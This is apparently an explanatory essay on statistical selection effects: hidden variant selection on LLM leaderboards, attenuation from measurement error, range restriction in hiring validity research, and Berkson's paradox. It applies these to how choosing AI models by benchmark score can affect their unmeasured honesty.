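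*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many hidden variants a developer could have tried before its published lead stopped being good evidence that it had a better model than its rival. In the paper's main illustration, a developer that tried 27 related variants needs the same lead as one that tried 5 to 19 unrelated ones, depending on how alike the 27 are.

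How similar the results of a model's variants are depends on the score used to rank them. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU (14,042 questions) and GSM8K (1,319 mathematics problems). The variants' results had a correlation of 0.90 across all the questions, but only 0.46 for the average of the two test scores. The average weights both tests equally, so most of its chance error comes from GSM8K, the shorter test, where the variants agreed less. When Yang and Chen treated whole MMLU subjects, instead of single questions, as the source of luck, the correlation rose to 0.92. Since outsiders cannot see a company's hidden variants, they report results for a range of correlations instead of a single correction.

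For most claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard, hidden variants make no difference because the lead is already too small to support the claim. Yang and Chen examined 394 claims that a model was better than a close neighbour from another developer. To pass a standard statistical test, the lead had to be more than about 1.64 times its standard error. Only three claims passed, even before any allowance for selection. The median lead was 0.17 times its standard error, and two equally good models would differ by more than that over 85% of the time. With almost 400 models in one ranking, most neighbours are too close to separate, even with 28,659 questions. Models much further apart may still differ clearly.

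Yang and Chen then asked whether the three remaining claims would still hold if the developer had tried 27 variants. One did under a correction that assumes nothing about how similar the variants are. The claim to first place did not, because under that correction it holds only up to 11 hidden variants. For it to hold with 27, every pair of variants would need a correlation of at least 0.69 in the main analysis, or 0.85 once the researchers allowed for errors in their other estimates. They suggest that leaderboards ask developers to report how many candidates they tried and to provide a record showing that they fixed the list before seeing any results.

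### How luck weakens the effect on other traits

A lucky draw of questions raises a variant's score without making it more or less honest. The more a ranking depends on luck, the less selection changes honesty in either direction. Psychologists call the underlying effect attenuation, meaning that measurement error makes a correlation look weaker than it is. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the standard formula:

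observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that comes from real differences between candidates instead of chance. It is 1 for a measure without error and 0 for pure luck. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) combined several leaderboard benchmarks into a single ability score and found a reliability of 0.79, which it calls moderate. Suppose true ability and true honesty have a correlation of −0.4 and the honesty test has a reliability of 0.6. A researcher would then observe a correlation of −0.4 × √(0.79 × 0.6), or about −0.28.

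The predicted change in true honesty does not depend on the honesty test's reliability, because the developer does not use that test to choose a model. The correlation between the measured score and true honesty is −0.4 × √0.79, or about −0.36. Choosing the best of 27 models has a selection intensity of 2.0, and multiplying this by the correlation gives a predicted loss of 0.71 standard deviations. The table shows how this changes with the reliability of the score, with both effects in standard deviations of the true trait.

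| Reliability of the score | Gain in true ability | Change in honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +2.0 | −0.80 |
| 0.79 | +1.8 | −0.71 |
| 0.5 | +1.4 | −0.57 |
| 0.2 | +0.9 | −0.36 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the true correlation were +0.4, the last column would show gains of the same size. A noisy score therefore reduces the effect of selection on honesty, whether that effect is harmful or beneficial.

A test's reliability depends on how much the true scores of the models being compared vary. On a 500-question test where models score around 79%, the standard error is about 1.8 points. If the true scores of the models on a leaderboard have a standard deviation of 10 points, the test's reliability is about 0.97. If the true scores of checkpoints from one run have a standard deviation of only 1 point, it is about 0.23. In practice, 0.23 is somewhat too low, because checkpoints that answer the same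 questions share part of their error, and shared error does not affect their order.

Scores also change from one checkpoint to the next. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, spanned 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of small models. Such noise may help explain why Chang and colleagues gained almost nothing by choosing the most accurate checkpoint of a run. If the true correlation between ability and honesty were the same among checkpoints as among leaderboard models, selecting by score would change honesty by fewer standard deviations among checkpoints.

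The attenuation formula assumes the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If a researcher takes both the score and the honesty measure from the same answers, a lucky set of questions could affect both and create a correlation that is only noise.

Measurement error can also hide a real conflict between score and honesty. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that a measure with a reliability of 0.40 cannot show a correlation above about 0.63 with anything, however strong the true relation is. It adds that many measurements of language models fall well below the usual standards of reliability.

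Researchers can check whether noise explains a weak correlation by splitting their data in half and seeing how well the halves agree. *The Illusion of Robustness* measured how irrelevant text in a prompt changed eight models' accuracy on each question, and found almost no correlation between the changes in one model and those in another. It then split each model's trials in half. On the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the correlation between the two halves was at least 0.60 for every model. The formula 2*r*/(1 + *r*) converts this to a reliability of at least 0.75 for the full data, which has twice as many trials as each half. Noise could therefore have shrunk the correlations between models by at most a quarter, which is too little to explain the near-zero values. A near-zero correlation between benchmark score and honesty needs the same check before a developer treats it as evidence that selection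 is harmless.

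## What hiring research found about test scores

An employer who hires by test score needs to know whether the score predicts job performance. Industrial-organizational psychologists, who study people at work, check this by validating the test. In the simplest design, applicants take the test, the employer hires some of them, and months later researchers measure how well each person hired does the job. The correlation between test scores and later performance is the test's predictive validity. It is a pool correlation like *r*, with job performance in place of honesty.

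Most studies take a shortcut by testing people who already work for the employer and comparing their scores with their current performance. According to Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, these "concurrent" studies make up about 80% of those in the field's meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies.

Hiring studies usually measure job performance by supervisors' ratings, which are noisy. Two supervisors' ratings of the same people correlate at about 0.61 for non-managerial jobs and 0.46 for managers. Researchers correct for this noise with the attenuation formula, which raises a correlation of 0.24 between test scores and ratings among non-managers to 0.31. They don't correct for noise in the test, because an employer has to choose by the noisy score, just as a developer has to choose by a noisy benchmark.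 Objective records are also somewhat noisy. In a study of supermarket cashiers, the number of items each cashier processed per minute in one week correlated at 0.80 with the number in another week.

### Why a good test looks weak among the people it selected

An employer sees job performance only for the people it hired. If it hired them for their test scores, they all scored well, and the small differences between their scores explain little of the difference in their job performance. Psychologists call this narrowing of scores "range restriction."

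The size of the effect follows from the straight line used earlier for score and honesty. Let performance be *rs* + *e*, where *s* is the test score, both measures are in standard deviations, and *e* has a variance of 1 − *r*². Hiring by score alone leaves the slope *r* and the spread of *e* as they were, but it shrinks the standard deviation of the scores from 1 to some smaller number *u*. The variance of performance among those hired is then *r*²*u*² + 1 − *r*². A correlation equals the slope times the standard deviation of the scores, divided by the standard deviation of performance, which gives

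correlation among those hired = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

This is Thorndike's Case 2, named after the psychologist Robert Thorndike. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* gives the example of Austrian medical schools, which admit students solely by an entrance examination. Researchers normally use the formula in reverse, to estimate the correlation among all applicants from the correlation among those admitted.

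If scores are normally distributed and an employer hires the top-scoring tenth of applicants, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is 0.41 times that among all applicants. A correlation of 0.50 between scores and another measure falls to 0.23 among those hired. The table gives results for other correlations and selection rates.

| Correlation among all applicants | Among the top half | Among the top tenth | Among the top 1% |
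| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The test with a correlation of 0.50 works well for selection. The top tenth of scorers average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so by *r* × *i* they should perform 0.88 standard deviations better than people hired at random. But a manager who checks the test against the current staff will find a correlation of only 0.23 and may decide to drop it. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* cites the psychologist Cyril Burt, who more than half a century ago called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an examination as a means of selection by how well it ranks the people who were admitted.

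Studies of selection can lack later results for most applicants. *Selection and academic success of medical students in Hamburg, Germany* had them for only 22.7% of applicants, because the others never enrolled or produced no results.

Few employers hire by one test alone. When they select on something else, such as an interview, the spread of test scores among their staff narrows only to the extent that the interview and the test are correlated. If an employer hires the top tenth on an interview that has a correlation of 0.5 with the test, the standard deviation of test scores among staff will be 0.89 times that among applicants. At a correlation of 0.7, it will be 0.77 times. Psychologists call this indirect range restriction, and they disagree about how much of it there was in the old studies.

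### The dispute over the correction

In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published a summary of 85 years of research on hiring methods that more than 6,500 later works have cited. They reported a validity of 0.51 for tests of general cognitive ability, after correcting for noisy ratings and range restriction. In 2022 Sackett's team argued that many of the summary's validity figures were too high and published lower ones.

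| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Value that nine settings in ten exceed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interview (set questions and scoring) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Life-history questionnaire, scored by what predicted success before | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
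| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

Some of the changes come from newer data, but the main disagreement is about range restriction. To correct for it, researchers need to know how much scores varied among the applicants, which they can learn only from studies that tested applicants. Earlier meta-analyses took the average restriction in those studies and applied it to all the others, including the concurrent ones. Sackett and colleagues think this was a mistake. People in a concurrent study were hired before they took the test, so any restriction is indirect. They calculate that indirect restriction matters only if the test correlates at about 0.70 or more with whatever the employer actually used to choose people, and the employer also hired no more than about a tenth of the applicants. Different kinds of tests rarely correlate above 0.50.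 When the variation among applicants is unknown, Sackett and colleagues do not correct for range restriction, because they would rather understate a test's validity than overstate it.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, replied that restriction in concurrent studies can be large. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, then added several arguments. One is that restriction depends on the kind of test. The spread of personality scores among employees is at least 0.9 times the spread among applicants, but for ability tests the ratio is nearer 0.7. If the correlation among employees is 0.31, Thorndike's formula gives 0.34 among applicants at a ratio of 0.9, and 0.42 at a ratio of 0.7. (The formula is only a rough guide here, since it assumes that the employer hired by the test alone.)

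Oh and colleagues also point to two large meta-analyses from the 1980s, which found about the same correlations in concurrent studies as in studies of applicants. If only the applicant studies had heavy restriction, their correlations should be lower. The similarity is evidence against Sackett's view, but not strong evidence, because the two kinds of study differ in other ways that could offset the effect of restriction. For example, applicants have more reason than employees to try hard on a test and to fake their answers.

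Third, they argue that restriction may have occurred even when there is no data about the applicants. They would estimate the applicants' spread from national figures for people applying for all kinds of work, then reduce it somewhat because applicants for any one job are more alike. Sackett himself co-wrote a 1994 study that put the reduction for ability tests at about 10%.

Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argues that employers select for ability even when they give no ability test, because they ask for degrees and hold interviews, and both are related to ability. People also tend to move into jobs that suit their abilities. He adds that even in Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 analysis, work samples predicted job performance slightly better than ability tests did, and structured interviews predicted it equally well. Schmidt and Hunter favoured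 ability tests partly because they are cheap, suit almost any job and have a large body of research behind them.

Sackett's team answered the first of these critiques in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023). They say they support correction when a researcher has the applicants' data. But the studies in meta-analyses often don't record how the employer hired its staff, and the team thinks the settings that Oh, Le and Roth describe are too uncommon to account for most of those studies. If so, leaving out the correction makes the estimate only modestly too low.

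Later work suggests that Kulikowski is right about the sorting, but much of it now happens before anyone applies. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, examined 649 correlations between ability and performance from four periods. They found that applicants for the same occupation have become more alike in ability, which they attribute to the growth of education and to employers who demand degrees. An employer can choose only among the people who apply, so it needs the correlation in that group, not the one estimated by correcting for the whole working population. When Steel and Fariborzi used the spread within occupations, the corrections were minimal in about 75% of cases. The correlations themselves had also dropped. At the extremes, ability accounted for 42.3% of the variance in performance in the old corrected figures (a correlation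 of 0.65) and 2.6% in recent ones (0.16).

*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people. The average observed correlation between ability and job performance was 0.16. It rose to 0.22 after the researchers corrected for noisy performance ratings in all the studies and for range restriction only in those that followed applicants. One possible reason for the low figure, according to Sackett and colleagues, is that manufacturing jobs dominated the old studies, whereas more people now work in teams, and their supervisors also rate them on cooperation, which depends less on ability.

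We may never know how much range restriction the twentieth-century studies contained, because nobody recorded how the applicants scored. For an employer hiring now, the evidence favours a figure well below 0.51. Some psychologists would not use a corrected figure at all. *Hocus pocus and hydraulics functions* argues that real workplaces contain both noise and restriction, so a correlation corrected for them does not describe any actual workplace.

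Validity also varies widely between settings. For structured interviews, Sackett and colleagues suggest reading the estimate as 0.42 "plus or minus .24". They also note that the methods that now rank highest are mostly specific to a job. *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* argues that structured interviews predict performance well partly because they are structured and partly because a good one tests the same skills that the supervisor later rates.

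### What ability tests leave out

All these figures are correlations with overall performance, which combines several kinds of conduct. Task performance is the work in the job description, such as assembling parts or teaching a class. *Task Performance and Contextual Performance* (Borman and Motowidlo, 1997) distinguishes it from contextual performance, which is helpful conduct beyond the job description. *Job Performance*, by Sonnentag, Volmer and Spychala, lists Borman and Motowidlo's five forms of contextual performance: volunteering for extra work, persisting with enthusiasm when a task needs it, helping others, following rules even when inconvenient, and defending the organisation's aims. Psychologists often call much the same thing organisational citizenship. Counterproductive conduct is harmful conduct such as theft, shirking or spreading rumours.

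Borman and Motowidlo report that supervisors give task and contextual performance roughly equal weight when they judge an employee overall. In Rotundo and Sackett's *The Relative Importance of Task, Citizenship, and Counterproductive Performance*, managers in five jobs rated employees from invented descriptions, and they differed in how much weight they gave each of the three kinds of conduct. A test's validity therefore depends partly on what the rater values. Murphy (2023) concludes in *Interpreting validity evidence* that psychologists should stop asking which single test is best, because two firms with identical jobs may define a good employee differently.

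The different kinds of performance also seem to have different causes. Sonnentag and colleagues write that ability is the main predictor of task performance, while motivation and personality are the main predictors of contextual performance. Most of the studies they review found only a weak relation between ability and helpful conduct.

Gonzalez-Mule, Mount and Oh (2014), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between General Mental Ability and Nontask Performance*, pooled studies of how ability relates to citizenship and counterproductive conduct. After corrections, ability had a correlation of 0.23 with citizenship across 43 samples, and of −0.02 with counterproductive conduct across 35. Five broad personality traits, taken as a group, mattered far more than ability for counterproductive conduct, about as much for citizenship, and less for task performance.

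An employer can use *r* × *i* to turn these correlations into a forecast. If it hires the top tenth of applicants by ability, its staff should be up to about 0.4 standard deviations above average in citizenship and within 0.04 standard deviations of average in their tendency to misbehave. An employer that hires for ability will therefore get about as many thieves and bullies as one that picks at random.

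The dispute over range restriction affects these two results unequally. Sackett and colleagues say their criticism is a reason to re-examine the research on ability and conduct. If the corrections were too large, the true correlation with citizenship is below 0.23. But a Case 2 correction for range restriction only moves a correlation further from zero, so undoing it would leave the other correlation, −0.02, close to zero. Hiring can also distort a correlation in another way, because an employer who selects for both ability and good character can create a negative correlation between them among its staff.

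The near-zero average also depends on who reports the misconduct. Fradera (2014), in *There's a problem with assuming the most intelligent candidates make the best employees*, explains that when the researchers excluded self-ratings, abler employees showed less misconduct. He thinks they misbehave as much as anyone but supervisors notice it less. The same pattern would appear if abler employees behaved better and were more honest about their lapses. An average can also hide differences between groups. Harris, in *The Inhibitory Effect of General Mental Ability*, found in two studies that personality predicts misconduct most strongly among people of low ability.

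### Fast workers who break the rules

Misconduct can be much more strongly related to measured output than to measured ability. In *Toxic Workers*, Housman and Minor (2015) studied 58,542 hourly workers in customer service and similar jobs at 11 firms. They counted workers as toxic if they were fired for a serious breach of company policy, such as fraud, violence or sexual harassment, and about 4.5% met this definition. For some of the workers, they also had daily records of how long each transaction took and how well the worker served the customer.

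Workers whom firms later dismissed for misconduct were faster than the rest. Among workers who were otherwise alike on the researchers' measures, one who took a standard deviation longer per transaction had a 56% lower risk of such a dismissal, and one whose quality was a standard deviation higher had a 27% lower risk. A firm that rewarded speed alone would therefore tend to favour workers more likely to commit serious misconduct, while a firm that rewarded quality would tend to avoid them. The paper's introduction calls toxic workers "much more productive than the average worker", but its later analysis notes that this need not hold once quality is taken into account.

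Two quantitative reasoning questions did not predict dismissal. One was correlated slightly positively with dismissal and the other slightly negatively, and both results could easily be due to chance. This fits the near-zero correlation in the meta-analysis, although two questions are a very rough test of ability.

Applicants who agreed that rules are made to be followed had about a 25% higher risk of being fired for breaking rules than those who said that it is sometimes necessary to break one. Housman and Minor suspect that some applicants gave the answer they thought would get them the job.

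The researchers also compared the value of avoiding a toxic worker with that of finding an outstanding one. A worker in the top 1% for output saves a firm up to $5,303 in wages for the extra labour it would otherwise need. A toxic worker costs the firm $12,489 to replace colleagues who leave as a result, not counting lawsuits or lost morale. These amounts apply to one kind of low-paid work and could be very different in jobs where a single star produces far more than anyone else.

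These results cover only the misconduct that firms discovered and punished. The true link between speed and misconduct is stronger than the measured link if managers tolerate more misconduct from fast workers, and weaker if managers watch fast workers more closely.

### What carries over to AI models

Range restriction applies to AI models as much as to people, because it depends only on the spread of the scores. Suppose 100 models' benchmark scores correlate at 0.50 with how useful the models are for a company's work. Among the ten highest scorers, the correlation should be about 0.23. If the company tries only those ten and finds that their scores hardly predict their usefulness, the benchmark may still have been a good way to choose the ten.

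By the same arithmetic, a buyer who chooses by score can miss harm to an unmeasured trait. If benchmark score and honesty have a correlation of −0.50 across the 100 models, the top ten are on average 0.88 standard deviations less honest than the whole pool. But the correlation within the ten is only −0.23, so a buyer who compares only those ten may see no sign that choosing by score favors less honest models. To see the difference in honesty, the buyer has to compare the top ten with lower-scoring models.

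Ten models are also too few to measure a correlation. If the true correlation were 0.23, 95% of ten-model samples would give a value between about −0.47 and +0.75, and roughly one in four would give a negative value. Hiring research has far more data, and its 2022 figure for cognitive ability is based on 884 samples with 88,894 people.

Job applicants are also much closer to independent cases than the models on a leaderboard are. Developers often start from the same openly available model and train it further, so 20 entries may have inherited much of their behaviour from one source. If that source happens to be both strong and honest, the 20 entries will produce a positive correlation between score and honesty that is a single observation repeated.

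Developers can tune a model to a test far more thoroughly than an applicant can prepare for one, so an estimate of the test's validity based on older models can quickly go out of date. Validity estimates for ability tests in hiring also went out of date, but over decades, as education changed who applied.

A benchmark may also show what a model can do under good conditions rather than what it usually does. Sackett and colleagues draw this distinction for people. Soldiers who repaired a radio while an observer checked off each step probably did their best, so the test showed their maximum performance. Their ordinary work over months also depends on how much effort they make. The researchers expect ability to predict maximum performance better than ordinary performance. With a model, the gap can come from the conditions of use instead of effort. A developer may run a benchmark with carefully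 chosen instructions and several attempts per question, while a customer types one hurried request.

An employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done the job, and most of the argument over Schmidt and Hunter's figures comes from that gap. A buyer of AI models can test the ones it did not choose, as the Amsterdam researchers did when they tested more than 30 for honesty, so it can measure the correlation across the whole pool without any correction. This works only for models the buyer can get access to, which excludes variants that a developer tested and discarded in private, although the developer can still test those.

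The near-zero correlation between ability and misconduct in employees is not a reliable estimate for AI models. An employee's character formed over decades, mostly without regard to any hiring test, whereas a model's skill and honesty can both come from the same few months of training.

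## How selection creates negative correlations

Two traits can be negatively correlated in a selected group even if they are unrelated or positively correlated in the pool the group came from. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who warned in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946) that hospital records can mislead doctors about which diseases occur together. His example was diabetes and gallbladder inflammation.

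In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, one person in ten has diabetes, one in ten has gallbladder disease, and the two diseases are unrelated. So 100 people have both, 900 have only diabetes, 900 have only gallbladder disease and 8,100 have neither. Each disease gives a person a 20% chance of going to hospital, and everyone also has a 5% chance of going for some other reason. The hospital will have about 39 patients with both diseases, 216 with diabetes alone, 216 with gallbladder disease alone and 405 with neither.

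In the town, 10% of people have gallbladder disease, whether or not they have diabetes. In the hospital, 15% of the diabetics have it, compared with 35% of the other patients. This is because a patient without diabetes must be there for some other reason, which is often gallbladder disease. A doctor who saw only the hospital patients might wrongly conclude that diabetes protects the gallbladder. *An analysis of Berkson's bias in case-control studies* traces the effect to how different hospitalization rates combine. Each disease affects 29% of the hospital's patients, compared with 10% of people in the town.

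### Both averages rise while the correlation falls

Selecting for two good traits can also create a negative correlation between them. Suppose a developer has a large pool of candidate models in which capability and honesty have a correlation of +0.30. The developer measures both traits in standard deviations, adds them and keeps the top tenth. A model that is average on one trait gets in only if it scores very high on the other. Among the models the developer keeps, the correlation is about −0.52.

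The easiest way to derive this is from the sum of the two traits and the difference between them. If each trait has a variance of 1 and their correlation is *r*, the sum has a variance of 2(1 + *r*) and the difference has a variance of 2(1 − *r*). Here these are 2.6 and 1.4. When two traits have equal variances, their correlation is

(variance of sum − variance of difference) / (variance of sum + variance of difference)

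which gives 1.2/4.0, or 0.30. Keeping the top tenth cuts the variance of the sum to 17% of what it was, from 2.6 to 0.44. If the traits are normally distributed, the difference is independent of the sum, so its variance stays at 1.4. The correlation among the models kept is therefore (0.44 − 1.4)/(0.44 + 1.4), or −0.52.

The selected models are also more capable and more honest than the pool average, by a mean of 1.4 standard deviations on each trait. The top tenth average 1.75 standard deviations above the pool on the sum of the two traits. One standard deviation of the sum is √2.6, or 1.61, so their sums average 2.8 above the pool's, and each trait contributes half of that.

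| Correlation in the whole pool | Among the top half on the sum | Among the top tenth on the sum | Average of each trait in the top tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.3 | −0.67 | −0.83 | +1.0 |
| 0 | −0.47 | −0.71 | +1.2 |
| +0.3 | −0.19 | −0.52 | +1.4 |
| +0.5 | +0.04 | −0.33 | +1.5 |
| +0.7 | +0.35 | −0.02 | +1.6 |

The average of each trait rises in every row, even when the traits are negatively correlated in the pool. A negative correlation among the chosen models is therefore not evidence that selection lowered either trait.

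The correlation can change sign in this way only if both traits influence the choice. If the developer selects by capability alone and the relation between the traits is linear, range restriction weakens the correlation but does not reverse it. Score and honesty did look opposed among the top three scorers in the invented pool of six variants, but that was because chance differences among only three variants can produce almost any correlation.

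### Evidence from hiring and admissions

Employers and universities often select applicants by the sum of several scores, so a high score can make up for a low one. Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007) warned in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations* that this can badly distort the correlation between two tests. They simulated 1,000 applicants whose scores on two tests had a correlation of 0.50, then selected half of them by various methods.

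| How the employer keeps half the applicants | Correlation among those kept |
| --- | --- |
| By the first test alone | 0.33 |
| By the first test, then by the second | 0.35 |
| By the sum, with the first test counting ten times as much | 0.25 |
| By the sum, with the first test counting three times as much | 0.13 |
| By the sum, with equal weights | 0.05 |

In the two-stage method, the employer first drops the lowest-scoring quarter of applicants on one test, then the lowest-scoring third of the remaining applicants on the other. This changes the correlation much less than adding the scores does, because a very high score on the second test can't make up for failing the first.

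The researchers also give a real example from Belgium, where admission to medical and dental studies depended on a total score that included tests of science knowledge and cognitive ability. About 30% of applicants passed. Among 1,787 who passed and enrolled, the correlation between the two tests was 0.13, which is surprisingly low for tests of this kind. After correcting for selection on the total score, the researchers estimated a correlation of 0.46 among all applicants. The usual correction, which assumes selection on one test alone, would have given 0.16.

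Higher scores on the ability test seemed to predict slightly worse grades among the students, with a correlation of −0.07, but the corrected correlation was +0.16. Yet the students had scored above the average applicant on both tests, by about 1.0 standard deviation in science and 0.7 in ability.

Sackett and colleagues then looked at 62 studies of the correlation between ability tests and interview ratings. The correlation averaged 0.19 in studies where the employer had not selected people on both, and 0.13 in studies where the employer had or might have. The difference is in the direction they expected, but it is small, and the two groups of studies may differ in other ways.

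The psychologist Robyn Dawes is credited with noticing in 1971 that two scores can be positively correlated among applicants but appear negatively correlated among those admitted. He was working on graduate admissions, and according to his later paper *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, the 1971 study tried to predict how faculty would rate graduate students. In a 1975 article in *Science*, he used the same reasoning to explain why grades and test scores predict so little about the later success of students at selective graduate schools.

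Suppose that grades and test scores have a correlation of 0.3 among applicants, and that success depends equally on both and has a correlation of 0.48 with each. If a school admits the top tenth of applicants by the sum of the two, each will have a correlation of only about 0.14 with success among its students. Students admitted with weak grades tend to have excellent test scores, so they do nearly as well as those with strong grades.

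Selection may also explain why several studies found that more intelligent people were less conscientious, meaning less careful and less hard-working. Some psychologists suggested that less able people work harder to make up for their lower ability. In 2014 Murray and colleagues proposed that the correlation might instead come from biased samples. Almost all of the studies used college students, and a person of modest ability who gets into college has probably worked hard to do so.

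In broader data, intelligence and conscientiousness are almost unrelated. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that runs psychological studies online, found essentially no correlation in its own study and cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Anglim and colleagues that found a correlation of −0.02. These results make it unlikely that intelligence itself makes people careless, but they do not prove that college admissions caused the earlier results, since small negative correlations can also arise by chance.

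### Google and the programming contests

The best-known example from the technology industry comes from Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, who said in a recorded talk that being good at programming competitions correlated with being worse at the job. Bloggers repeated this for years, and some readers concluded that contests teach bad habits, such as writing code too quickly.

Bartholomew Furrow, in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers*, traces the claim to a machine-learning model that a team at Google built in the mid-2000s to find which features of employees predicted good performance. The model gave participation in programming contests a negative weight. Furrow, who used to lead engineering for Google's own contest, Code Jam, thinks the company had put too much emphasis on contests when hiring. Google took him on as an intern when he had a physics degree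 and no work experience, after one phone interview and a good result in Code Jam.

He compares this to a basketball team that picks half its players on the advice of scouts and the other half from a list of the country's highest jumpers. The best jumpers on the team will be its worst players. Jumping high still helps in basketball, but the team chose those players only for their jumping.

*Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good on the job*, a blog post, makes the same argument with a simulation. It assumes that contest skill and job performance have a slight positive correlation among applicants. If Google could see how well everyone would perform and hired on that alone, the correlation among its employees would be positive, at almost 0.2. If Google gave contests too much weight, the correlation would be negative. The post concludes that Google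 should give contests less weight but not ignore them, as long as they help predict performance.

The explanation is sound in principle, but a real hiring process might not be accurate enough to produce a clearly negative correlation. In an appendix, Sackett and colleagues show that selection can reverse a positive correlation between two traits only if that correlation is smaller than the product of the two traits' correlations with the hiring score. Suppose contest skill and job performance have a correlation of 0.2 among applicants, and the hiring score has a correlation of 0.6 with contest skill and 0.42 with job performance, which is the 2022 estimate for structured interviews. The product is 0.25, just above 0.2, so hiring the top tenth of applicants would bring the correlation among employees to about −0.01. Google would have needed a more accurate hiring process, or one that depended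 more on contests, to produce a clearly negative correlation.

Furrow also doubts the original result. The model treated everyone who had taken part in a contest alike, so the winner of a major international contest counted the same as someone who had lost an easy regional round. The weight on a single feature is also hard to interpret when features overlap. In an ad-click prediction system he worked on, the predicted chance of a click fell when the user and advertiser were both in Germany. He suspects this was because another feature, a German word in the ad, had already raised it too far. He recalls hearing that senior engineers harshly criticised the Google study and that the project ended soon afterwards, though he warns that this is hearsay.

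Norvig eventually withdrew the claim. In an online comment, he said he regretted the confusion and that the correlation had appeared in a small early data set but went away when Google gathered more data. He concluded that anyone who collects data on many rare events will find some spurious correlations, "about which you can make up a story".

The stories about bad habits and selection therefore both explained a pattern that was probably noise. Contest skill may still be useful for hiring, because selection can hide a correlation. In the example above, a correlation of 0.2 among applicants almost disappears among the people hired.

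### Salespeople promoted to manager

Benson, Li and Shue (2019), in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, found a similar pattern in much more data and tried to rule out Berkson's paradox as the cause. They followed 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms from 2005 to 2011, during which 1,553 of the workers became managers. The Peter principle, from a satirical 1969 book, holds that firms promote people for being good at their current job until they reach one they are bad at.

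Firms favoured their best sellers. Doubling a worker's sales relative to colleagues was associated with a 32% higher chance of promotion in any month, and the top seller in a team was nearly three times as likely to be promoted as the average worker. To judge the managers, the researchers tracked workers who moved from one manager to another and measured how their sales changed. Workers sold about 6.1% less under a manager who had sold twice as much as another manager before promotion.

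Selection could still explain this. A firm that promotes a mediocre seller has probably noticed another strength, such as a talent for managing people. The mediocre sellers who became managers could then be better managers than the star sellers who did, even if sales and management skills were positively correlated across the whole workforce. *How to hire smarter than the market*, a blog post that models hiring as a choice between two traits, says the study's result is "the exact same theory" as the selection explanation of Norvig's claim.

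Benson and colleagues dealt with this problem in two steps, starting with borderline promotions. Firms promote more people in some months than in others, so some of the workers who become managers would have missed out in a slower month. Among these borderline managers, those from the bottom third of sellers raised their subordinates' sales the most, and those from the top third did worst. The estimates are imprecise, especially for the bottom third, but a difference this large would be very unlikely if the three groups were equally good at managing.

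The comparison shows that firms accept weaker management skills in candidates who are top sellers, and that they would get better managers by promoting fewer top sellers. It doesn't show that better sellers tend to be worse managers across the workforce, because a firm that promoted people on the sum of the two skills would also accept weaker managers among its best sellers.

In the second step, the researchers used the changes in promotion rates to estimate how well all the workers would have managed, including those who were never promoted. High sales still predicted worse management. On average, subordinates would have sold about 12% more under the teammates whom firms passed over than under the people promoted, so the firms did slightly worse than if they had picked at random. Promoting the worker in each team predicted to manage best would have raised subordinates' sales by about 30%.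 These estimates depend on assumptions about the form of the relationships, so they are less secure than the comparison of borderline managers.

If the estimates are right, promoting workers by sales lowered the level of managerial skill, as *r* × *i* predicts when two traits are negatively correlated in the whole pool. A negative correlation among promoted workers would not be enough by itself to show this harm.

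The firms may have had good reasons to accept it, because the hope of promotion encourages people to sell. Firms also risk losing top sellers when they pass them over. Workers who had outsold the teammate who got the job were 23 percentage points less likely to still be at the firm a year later than otherwise similar teammates.

In the same study, workers who shared credit for their sales with more colleagues were less likely to be promoted, after allowing for how much they sold, but those who did become managers tended to be better at it. Across all the workers, those who sold more tended to have more collaborators (a correlation of +0.19). The link between collaboration and good management was not statistically significant among borderline promotions, and the researchers call the teamwork results suggestive.

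### Why released models may look more opposed than they are

Developers rarely release a model on capability alone. The Olmo team and OpenAI, for example, also checked how their models behaved. The models that outsiders can study have therefore been selected for both capability and acceptable behaviour. The correlation between the two may be lower among these models than it was among the developers' candidates.

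How much selection lowers the correlation depends on how the developer combines the two traits. If every candidate has to meet a separate minimum for each trait, two unrelated traits stay unrelated among the candidates that pass, and a positive correlation between normally distributed traits gets weaker but remains positive. The rule for the Tamil model Agaram mostly used separate minimums. If developers let high capability make up for doubtful behaviour, the screen works more like a minimum on the sum of the two traits and can turn a positive correlation negative. OpenAI did something like this when it weighed a few testers' unease against good test results.

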